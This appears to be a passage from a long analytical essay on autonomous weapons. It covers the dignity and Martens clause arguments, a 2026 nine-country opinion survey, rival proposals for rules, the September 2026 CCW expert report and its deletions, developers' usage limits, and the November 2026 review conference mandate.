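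The conscript is a problem for the dignity argument because armies have always relied on frightened or bored young people who fire when ordered to. A defender can reply that the conscript might still refuse, and sometimes does, but then the possibility of refusal matters more than what he thinks about the victim. Closer To Truth's *Non-conscious on conscious violence* suggests that people's real objection is to non-conscious things killing conscious ones. That would explain why the conscript seems different from the weapon, however little he thinks. But the same objection would also apply to the landmine, and it does not explain why consciousness matters if the conscious killer never uses it to reconsider.

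### People, objects and digital dehumanisation

Heyns limits his argument to force against people, but it also seems to apply to weapons that target objects such as tanks or radars if people die in the attack. If a weapon recognises a tank and destroys it, the three or four crew members die without anyone having considered them, just as the sentry did. Heyns says the objection is even clearer for people who die incidentally, so he cannot easily exempt the crew. Only attacks that kill nobody, such as shooting down a missile or an uncrewed drone, fall outside the dignity argument.

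There are better reasons to treat weapons aimed at people more strictly. People can surrender by raising their hands, and a fighter is harder to tell from a farmer than a tank is from a tractor. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, partly because of growing concern about algorithmic bias, and stresses that this prohibition alone would not be enough.

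Campaigners also object to "digital dehumanisation", which means reducing people to data that is then used to make decisions that harm them. Heyns had expressed a similar worry about turning people into the noughts and ones of digital code. On this view, the wrong occurs when a sensor or database turns a person into a profile, rather than when the person is killed. The objection therefore applies to recommendation programs such as Lavender even though an officer approves each target, whereas the argument about machines deciding to kill does not.

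But if any use of data to select a target is dehumanising, the term is too broad, because it also covers a radar operator who sees a dot and a sniper who looks for a uniform. The objection is stronger when nothing outside the target profile can change the outcome. A sniper who sees a sentry drop his rifle can take that into account, while a weapon whose software detects only uniforms cannot. Better sensors would reduce this problem for the sentry, but someone whom a program flags because of phone records may never learn what the profile contains or have a chance to correct it.

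### The Martens clause

Opponents of autonomous weapons often connect these moral arguments to law through the Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, when treaties do not cover a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

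Lawyers disagree about what this clause does. On a modest reading, it only reminds states that customary law still applies where no treaty does. On a middle reading, unclear rules should be interpreted in light of humanity and public conscience. On the most ambitious reading, humanity and public conscience can by themselves make a weapon unlawful. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way to deal with fast-changing military technology. Yet it did not find that nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance, although many governments and millions of people had condemned them. It would be surprising if the clause did more against autonomous weapons, about which governments are divided.

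"Humanity" raises the same problem as dignity. Chengeta, in *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, notes that some scholars want to keep it out of the discussion because it is too vague, but defends its relevance by drawing on *ubuntu*, an African idea that Heyns explains as "I am because we are". *Ubuntu* gives humanity more content by tying the value of one person's life to the lives of others, but it does not establish which weapons are incompatible with humanity.

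*The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay published by the robot arms control group ICRAC, uses public feeling as political support for a treaty. It proposes "machines shall not decide to kill" as the treaty's core, and claims that almost everyone who thinks about machines deciding to kill finds the idea abhorrent. Public feeling can help to produce a treaty whatever the Martens clause means. A survey can test whether the revulsion is nearly universal.

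### What people in nine countries think

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026. The polling company Ipsos recruited them from online panels, with quotas for age, sex and region. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and within each group the software did progressively more of the task. The table gives average ratings for three of the six uses, and average agreement, also from 1 to 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

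| Country | Finding supply routes in satellite images | Suggesting attack options in combat | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide life and death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
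| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

The autonomous lethal system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. The last two columns are hard to reconcile, because the same samples strongly agreed that machines should never decide on life and death, yet gave lukewarm acceptance to a machine that kills without human intervention. The wording may explain some of this, since respondents could have taken a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units" to mean one that shoots at vehicles or missiles. Jungherr and colleagues expect that principled opposition to lethal autonomy would have predicted the ratings more strongly if the question had described an offensive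 weapon.

The averages may also overstate public acceptance, because they leave out people who rated none of the six uses. People with stronger principled objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to be in this group. It made up about 12 percent of respondents, most of whom rated nothing because they chose "cannot assess". In France, 28.5 percent chose "cannot assess" for all six uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China.

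Respondents' opinions about AI in general predicted their ratings better than their moral principles did. Other things being equal, respondents one standard deviation more optimistic about AI's benefits rated the autonomous lethal system 0.74 points higher, while those one standard deviation more opposed to lethal autonomy in principle rated it only 0.17 points lower. People who saw greater risks in AI rated the system slightly higher, perhaps because they expected other countries to build one.

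Earlier polls found clearer opposition. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that 55 percent of Americans opposed fully autonomous weapons. Ipsos polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots put opposition at 61 percent across 26 countries in 2018 and 62 percent across 28 countries two years later. Michael Horowitz reported in 2016 that Americans became more supportive when they heard that other countries were developing such weapons or that using them would protect American troops. The polls differ too much in their questions and countries to show whether opinion has softened since.

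### Whether polls can settle the matter

A poll cannot show that killing the sentry was wrong, just as slavery was not right when majorities accepted it. But polls can show whether many people share the premise of a moral argument, which matters to anyone trying to persuade them, and whether people would live in greater fear of autonomous weapons than of soldiers. Such fear would be a harm whether or not the dignity argument is sound.

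Polls also do not make law, because states create it by signing treaties or through general practice that they regard as obligatory. Even on the most ambitious reading of the Martens clause, "conscience" suggests a settled conviction. The 2026 survey probably did not measure one, since the answers depended so much on the question asked and on respondents' enthusiasm for AI.

A better survey would describe the sentry, a tank crew and an incoming missile separately, present arguments from both sides, and vary how many mistakes the weapon makes. Jungherr and colleagues recommend similar experiments that vary the level of human oversight and the battlefield outcome. If most people still objected to a weapon that made a tenth as many mistakes as soldiers, their objection would not depend on accuracy, though philosophers would still have to work out whether the objection was correct.

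## The principles and rules that have been proposed

People who disagree about dignity or responsibility can still agree on a rule. One government might limit where a munition may search out of respect for persons, and another because it distrusts classifiers, but the limit protects the same villagers. Since 2017, AI researchers, the Red Cross, diplomats, defence ministries and technology companies have all proposed limits on autonomous weapons. Many take a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting all others. They differ mainly over which weapons to prohibit and how to describe the human's part in an attack.

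### From Asilomar to Geneva

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers and others together at Asilomar in California. They endorsed 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90 percent of the participants supported. One is that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The principles also include avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, strictly controlling AI that improves itself, and being able to find out why an AI system caused harm.

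The principle on human control is weaker than it sounds, because a general who lets a munition pick its own targets has chosen to delegate that decision and so complies. A government can also easily accept the principle on arms races while it builds the weapons, by saying that its rivals started the race.

The CCW's parties adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, affirming that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They called for a responsible chain of human command, legal reviews, protection against hacking and theft, and risk assessments during design, development, testing and deployment. They also warned against describing the weapons as if they were human. On the human role, they agreed only that "human-machine interaction" should ensure lawful use and may take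 various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. An army could comply by testing and reviewing a munition, then having an officer launch it to search for targets over a town for six hours.

By 2021 many governments wanted prohibitions on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2021) describes a group of ten countries, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, that proposed banning fully autonomous weapons, all autonomous weapons aimed at people, and any that lacked sufficient predictability, reliability, oversight or explainability. Brazil, Chile and Mexico wanted to ban weapons too complex for a human to understand or explain. Taken literally, their proposal would rule out almost any weapon with a learned image classifier.

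### The Red Cross's two tiers

The ICRC's proposal of May 2021 is the best-known version of the two-tier approach. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all others, it would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armies may use them, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians. It would also require a person to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene.

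ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives exact wording for two of these rules. The first would ban any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted phrase resembles the definition of an antipersonnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status. For example, a civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a weapon launched in between would not detect the change.

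The ban on targeting people is the more disputed rule. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon used against people would not seriously risk attacking civilians, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons. Although the ban would also cover Arkin's robot at the checkpoint, it would give up very little at present, because nobody has shown that such a robot would work in a town. States could agree to reconsider the ban if the evidence changed. Soldiers could still use software that advises them at the checkpoint, which may provide much of the same benefit.

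### Declarations on military AI

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it. It is not legally binding and prohibits no weapon. Endorsing states agree to put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, train personnel to resist automation bias, use methods that others can audit, define each system's purpose, and test systems throughout their life cycles. They should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. For systems that keep learning, they should check that critical safety features have not degraded.

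The declaration covers all military uses of AI, including programs that recommend targets, which the UN drafts leave out. Its measures on training and auditing are therefore relevant to Minab and Gaza in a way that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not be. However, it sets no minimum standard for reviewing a target. The first version committed states to keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the revision dropped this commitment.

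REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. The first, in The Hague, produced a general call to action that the United States and China joined. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, but not China, endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action" that restored the commitment on nuclear weapons. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

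The A Coruña principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encourage clear chains of command, and call for risk assessments, testing and training. States would share information about their oversight arrangements where national security allows. Little of this goes beyond what the United States had accepted in its own declaration, so its refusal probably had more to do with the change of government in Washington than with the content.

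### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, is more detailed than any of these declarations. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must allow its commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." A weapon should complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it should stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

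The directive sets no minimum for "appropriate". Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that the necessary judgement varies with the system, the mission and the surroundings, so a defence against drones may need less human input than a loitering munition in a city. At the UN talks in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argues that the law of war already requires judgement where it matters, that a fixed standard would put armies at a disadvantage against less scrupulous enemies, and that people remain accountable in any case.

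The choice between "judgement" and "control" matters most after launch. The American term, "judgement", emphasises the quality of the commander's decision, while "control" also covers what the weapon does afterwards. A commander who studies a town carefully and then releases a munition for six hours has exercised judgement, but has little control if they cannot anticipate or limit what it will attack in the sixth hour.

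The Lieber Institute post adds that a rigid requirement of meaningful human control could force operators into "constant manual mode". None of the main accounts requires that, and even Amoroso and Tamburrini allow exceptions for automatic missile defences. The post also says the directive guarantees that operators can override a weapon when necessary. This overstates the directive's protection, because it allows weapons that nobody supervises once they are in flight.

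The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until about September to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the public statement of its policy. The main questions about an update are whether it keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", whether senior officials still have to approve each new autonomous weapon, and whether the definition expands to include software that commands many drones, as CSIS has urged.

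### China's five conditions

China has told the UN talks that it supports banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it gave such weapons five features:

- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of the conditions, the scenario or the target.
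- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five to be banned, which is the natural reading, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to build. It would not cover the munition that hunts radars, because that munition chooses between targets. It would also not cover the Russian Molniya drones if their software had fixed weights. A state can therefore support a ban this narrow without giving up any weapon it plans to use.

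China's description of *acceptable* weapons is much stricter. They must always stay under human control, comply with the law of war and let people suspend them at any time. That would exclude a drone that attacks after losing its radio link, although the American directive permits such a drone. But a weapon can fail this test without having the five features of an unacceptable one, so many of the most important weapons fall between the two categories. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, China's approach keeps a rhetorical commitment to human control while leaving ample room for interpretation.

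The last column of the table contains inferences about how each proposal would apply to a munition that flies over a town for six hours, searching for radars to attack.

| Proposal | Weapons it would prohibit | The human role | Munition over the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | None | Choosing what to delegate | Permitted |
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | None beyond existing law | Responsibility within a chain of command | Permitted if its use complies with the law of war |
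| Red Cross position, 2021 | Unpredictable ones and those that target people | Supervision and timely intervention | Not permitted; too long a search among civilians |
| China's working paper, 2022 | Those with all five features | Being able to suspend an acceptable weapon | Not banned, but acceptable only if people can suspend it |
| US directive, 2023 | None as a category | Appropriate levels of judgment | Possible after senior review |
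| Political Declaration, 2023 | None | Senior oversight, training and care | Permitted after review and testing |
| REAIM principles, 2026 | None | Responsibility and clear command | Permitted |

### The rolling text of December 2025

The GGE's rolling text went further than its 2019 principles because it was meant to supply elements for an instrument. The December 2025 version contains separate provisions on prohibitions, human control, the weapon's life cycle and accountability.

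**Prohibitions.** States may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. Existing law already forbids this. A second clause forbids using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". This clause is more useful for learning systems because it makes a weapon's legality depend on where it is used. An army might lawfully use a weapon whose classifier was trained on summer photographs against ships at sea but not against vehicles in a snowbound village.

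Under another clause, states are to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that they could not use lawfully, but may keep a few for training and countermeasures. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some participants saw this exception as a loophole. The chair replied that the exception came from the treaty on cluster munitions. Critics pointed out that the draft had left out the reporting duties that accompany it there.

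**Human judgement and control.** The text says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of the weapons lawful. A human must assess the legal obligations, with particular regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions, and the chain of command must give "due regard" to ethical considerations. The text does not specify whether the human must assess each attack, so an army could argue that one assessment before a six-hour mission is enough. UNIDIR noticed this ambiguity in 2014.

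**Limits on operation.** States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The text gives no figures for these limits, so a perimeter could enclose a farmyard or a province. The weapon should also have a way for people to deactivate it in time "and/or" a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" means that a munition with a self-destruct timer but no radio link complies, even though nobody can stop it if civilians appear.

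The clause on machine learning also has a gap. Under it, a weapon should not be able to change its "mission parameters" significantly without human intervention, including by learning in real time. Those parameters are presumably things like "tanks, inside this valley, until noon". A classifier that kept adjusting its weights in flight could start to classify tractors as tanks without any change in the parameters. A rule against changing the classifier in flight would be simpler to check and address the more dangerous kind of learning.

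**Life-cycle measures.** Before fielding a weapon, and afterwards where relevant, states should review its legality, test it in realistic simulations, train its users, and prevent or mitigate automation bias and bias in the data. They should also review any modification with a "significant impact" on how the weapon finds and attacks targets. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, asked the group to delete "significant". The experiments on retraining support this request, because engineers have to rerun the old tests to learn whether an update was significant.

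**Accountability.** States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, since responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States should provide interfaces and instructions that operators can understand, and must have internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have been unlawful. The passengers' families in the bus case would gain little from this, because the state would investigate itself, would not have to publish anything, and would owe them no compensation under the text.

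A separate clause requires states to take all of these rules into account in the "design, development, and use" of the weapons.

### What the states agreed in September 2026

The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the text in June 2026 and put it into a draft report in July, according to the transcript of the United Nations session that opened on 31 August. The July draft was stronger than the December text in one important respect, since the ICRC said it required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, words that some participants had wanted in the December text. However, it no longer restricted the weapons to military objects, which made it weaker in that respect.

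Much more was removed in the final week. The table compares the December text and the July and 3 September drafts with the report the group adopted, as Human Rights Watch describes it.

| Subject | December 2025 | Drafts of July and 3 September 2026 | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Rules apply to design and development as well as use | Included | Removed |
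| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Included in July | Removed |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | Included in July | IHL only |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | No such clause | Included | Removed |
| Explainability | No such clause | In July's draft, gone by 3 September | Removed |

The report still contains a definition, a statement that lawful use requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. In den Bosch told a later United Nations meeting that the report also specifies how people exercise control and requires that they can understand the weapons' use and expected effects. A Lieber Institute post on the final report concludes that it does little more than repeat existing law. This criticism is fair for the prohibitions but less fair for the measures on human control, because a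 general duty to take feasible precautions does not specifically require engineers to provide a way to switch a weapon off.

According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair clarified that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its main purpose. A drone that pilots normally steer therefore counts as autonomous if it has a mode in which it selects and attacks targets by itself. The chair also explained that officers have determined the targets when they pick out a particular formation for attack, but that the weapon is still autonomous when they name a class of object and leave the weapon to find examples. The American directive draws the same line between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

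In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the morning session on 3 September, the chair explains why the clause on making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons was dropped. Some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and "should" might have weakened their existing duties. Germany, Ireland and others regretted the cut but said that a later negotiation could restore the clause.

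The other loss came as the drafts moved from "human judgement and control" towards "control and human judgement", in which "human" describes only "judgement". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session, had urged states to attach "human" to both nouns. The change would matter if a government argued that one program supervising another counts as control. Stop Killer Robots thought the draft of 3 September still recognised control as something people exercise.

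Russia also objected to the phrase "it is prohibited", which it considered bad style for an expert report, and preferred "must not be used", though both wordings would require the same conduct from soldiers. India sympathised. Norway replied that the two phrases mean much the same but that "prohibited" shows the two-tier approach more clearly, and Switzerland noted that the CCW's preamble refers to prohibiting weapons. Turkey's closing statement lists the first two of these paragraphs among those that use "must", which suggests that Russia prevailed.

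### What the deletions change in practice

**Predictability and reliability.** The United Nations transcript of the afternoon session on 3 September records objections to the clause on these two concepts. The United States preferred to delete the clause, questioned its terminology, and wanted the surrounding measures to state that their purpose was compliance with the law of war. It was willing to keep working on the concepts but expected this to take much longer. Israel said nobody had explained what standards the words set or how these related to the law. Turkey argued that absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems and asked for a qualifier such as "reasonably".

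Turkey was right that no one could demand absolute predictability. But Pakistan, which wanted to keep the clause, agreed and was open to any qualifier, so Turkey's objection supported qualifying the clause rather than deleting it. Israel's complaint was stronger, although a speaker from Nottingham University had offered definitions earlier in the session, such as defining reliability as the probability that a weapon functions correctly.

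The loss of predictability may matter less than the loss of reliability. Switzerland asked how an army could comply with the law without predicting a weapon's effects, and the report still requires that people can understand those effects. But people can understand a weapon and know that it is unreliable. In the village example, the classifier's engineers know that about half of its flags are wrong, and a requirement to understand its effects would not oblige them to make it more accurate. Without the clause, they have to rely on the general rules against indiscriminate attacks, which contain no testing standard.

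The Nottingham speaker defined **traceability** as recording and retaining a system's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct its behaviour. Israel objected specifically to this word, while Pakistan could not see how states would ensure accountability without it. In the bus case, a stored image with the score of 0.94 would show investigators that the pipes on the roof had caused the classifier's error. The report keeps its accountability provisions but no longer calls for the records needed to make them work.

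A future rule would have to address how to preserve a munition's records, since the munition destroys its memory when it explodes and cannot transmit the records first if it has no radio link. States could require it to store them in a casing that survives, as aircraft do. They could at least require the army to keep the exact software version, launch settings and test results, which costs little even for a cheap drone.

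The chair removed the word "explainability" before the others, and it was the hardest requirement to satisfy. A strict reading would have excluded most learned classifiers, while a loose one would have accepted any plausible-sounding explanation of why the software chose a target. At present, keeping records and measuring error rates would protect civilians better than requiring explainability.

Russia called the clause on design and development redundant, arguing that the group's earlier agreements on design still stood. It offered to insert one from 2019, under which states consider the risks of civilian casualties, loss of control and acquisition by terrorists while they design and test a weapon. Brazil replied that the clause appeared nowhere else in the text and that design was the most critical phase. Pakistan added that keeping the clause would do no harm even if it was redundant.

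Brazil had the better argument, because an engineer decides whether a drone that loses its target returns home or searches for another one, and a commander at the front may be unable to change that setting. A rule that binds only the user applies after that decision has been made. A duty to consider risks during design is also weaker than a duty to build a weapon that can operate within the limits on its use. National legal reviews could partly make up for the weaker rule, but only in the few states that carry them out.

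**Ethical considerations.** The United States had said in general terms that the text must state legal rules accurately and make clear where something is not a legal rule. That approach makes a duty to consider ethics an obvious candidate for removal, and the chair had already begun to separate legal from ethical obligations in the December text. In practice the clause could not have stopped much, because anyone can easily claim to have given "due regard" to unspecified considerations. But it did give an officer a reason to hold back from a lawful attack, for example on children whom an armed group had forced to carry rifles. Without the clause, an officer who hesitates has to find a legal reason.

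**Other international law.** Human Rights Watch says that the report now refers only to the law of war. The chair's summary refers to international law that applies in armed conflict, which could include some human rights law. Either way, the report does not cover police or border guards who use such weapons in peacetime. This limit is natural for a convention about warfare, but it leaves out one of the uses the ICRC fears most.

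Turkey joined the consensus only after stating for the record that, in its view, the report creates no new obligations and does not require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia likewise told the later meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes. The parties have therefore agreed on a definition and a list of measures but still disagree about how much control those measures require.

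### Limits that developers set

Companies can also restrict what armies do with their software. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven Smart System. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. It removed this pledge in February 2025. Its leaders argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. In its new principles, Google promises appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. These commitments would not exclude an autonomous weapon that a government considered lawful.

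Google could drop its pledge because the pledge was unilateral, whereas Anthropic's limits were terms in its dealings with a customer, the Pentagon. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Lieber Institute, the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the best current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The company's objection to these weapons was therefore based on the state of the technology, and better models could remove it.

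In response, President Trump told federal agencies at the end of February to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim, and neither settled whether a supplier may insist on such a limit.

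The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. But a manufacturer may refuse to supply a product for uses it considers unsafe, and Anthropic was in a good position to know how unreliable its models were. "Any lawful use" is also less of a restriction than it sounds, because no treaty bans fully autonomous weapons as such and the Pentagon's directive permits them after review.

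OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and the contract refers to existing policy on human control. The directive that sets this policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the contract may prohibit little that the directive allows. The Pentagon could also change the directive, but OpenAI said that its contract refers to the law and policy in force when the two sides signed, so a later change should not weaken the contract.

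## Whether rules on autonomous weapons can bind and be enforced

A treaty on autonomous weapons raises three separate questions: whether its rules are legally binding, whether anyone can detect breaches, and whether states would comply even without a court to enforce them. OpenAI could sue if the Pentagon broke its contract with the company, but a government whose enemy breaks a rule of war usually has no court to turn to. Sceptics who conclude from this that a treaty would be pointless are treating the three questions as one.

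Whether a rule is binding and whether it can be enforced are separate questions. The Chemical Weapons Convention is binding and has its own inspectors, yet Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. In 1991, by contrast, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. Both sides moved thousands of warheads into storage or dismantled them, although American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised.

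Legal force still makes a difference. States that ratify a treaty usually have to write it into their own law, so a prosecutor can charge an official or a manufacturer who breaks it. Leaving a treaty requires formal notice, often months in advance, while a government can drop a voluntary promise at any time. The United States, for example, removed the commitment on nuclear weapons from its declaration on military AI nine months after issuing it.

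### One objection is enough

The CCW's parties decide whether to negotiate a treaty by consensus rather than by vote. The chair proposes a text and adopts it if nobody objects, so any one of the 128 parties can stop it (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). If each party had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting, a text would pass only about 28 percent of the time (0.99¹²⁸). Real objections aren't independent, because allies consult one another, but the calculation helps explain why drafts shrink.

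A protocol to the convention binds only the parties that accept it, so Russia could stay outside a protocol on autonomous weapons and continue as before. Because the parties decide by consensus, Russia can also stop the other 127 from adopting one. It has reason to do so because a treaty would make it harder even for states that don't join to sell these weapons or defend their use.

The advantage of consensus is that any text adopted has the consent of the governments most likely to use the weapons. At an earlier session, described in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Austria warned that adopting a poor definition just to reach consensus could damage the discussions for decades. The United States replied that the group could achieve both quality and consensus. The September 2026 report partly supports each side because it contains a usable definition but lost several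 safeguards in its last week.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations on a binding protocol. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, describes an Irish-led timetable of three sessions totalling 25 days in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. The expert group had met for only 30 days over the previous three years.

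Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) had reported that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the long-standing practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. The delegates got around the objection by talking informally, without the observers. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR.

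*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the following days, including how the wording changed. Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, publishes Løvold's newsletter, so his judgements are partisan.

| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority supported |
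| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

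Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and report in 2028.

The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty, although campaigners treated the loss of "negotiate" as the main defeat. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty five years later. The new mandate also goes a little further, because the group must now write the instrument, whereas its previous mandate, quoted in a United Nations (2025) document, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument".

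The more serious problem is that the decision doesn't settle whether the instrument will be legally binding. According to Jurist, states will choose between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework only after drafting the text, and the consensus rule will apply again. Russia or the United States could spend two years weakening the text in exchange for a treaty and then refuse the treaty. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" also removes any promise that the instrument will have two tiers, though the September report gives negotiators a basis for both tiers.

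Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding deal that year. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

### Why governments disagreed

Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. In a paper it cited at the conference, it also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Russia is right that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, but the law does not specify how long a munition may search or how well its classifier must perform. Governments that decide these questions separately will reach different answers. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria had warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the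 United Nations transcript.

At the same meeting, the United States wanted more time because, it said, the experts had not settled how existing rules apply to these weapons or when states should review modified weapons. It asked for more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The experiments on retrained detectors showed that reviewing modified weapons is a hard problem. But states can negotiate for longer without making the rules optional, as they did when they spent more than a decade negotiating the binding Chemical Weapons Convention.

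India feared that rules would stigmatise new technology and impede legitimate research, and pointed out that states face different security threats. The point about threats is stronger, because a country with a hostile neighbour loses more if it complies and the neighbour does not. A rule about weapons could avoid restricting civilian research, as the ban on blinding lasers did not restrict laser eye surgery.

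Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The diplomats spoke anonymously and were on the side that favoured such rules. Still, requiring consensus makes quiet resistance easy, because a government that dislikes a text can let Russia object to it and take the blame.

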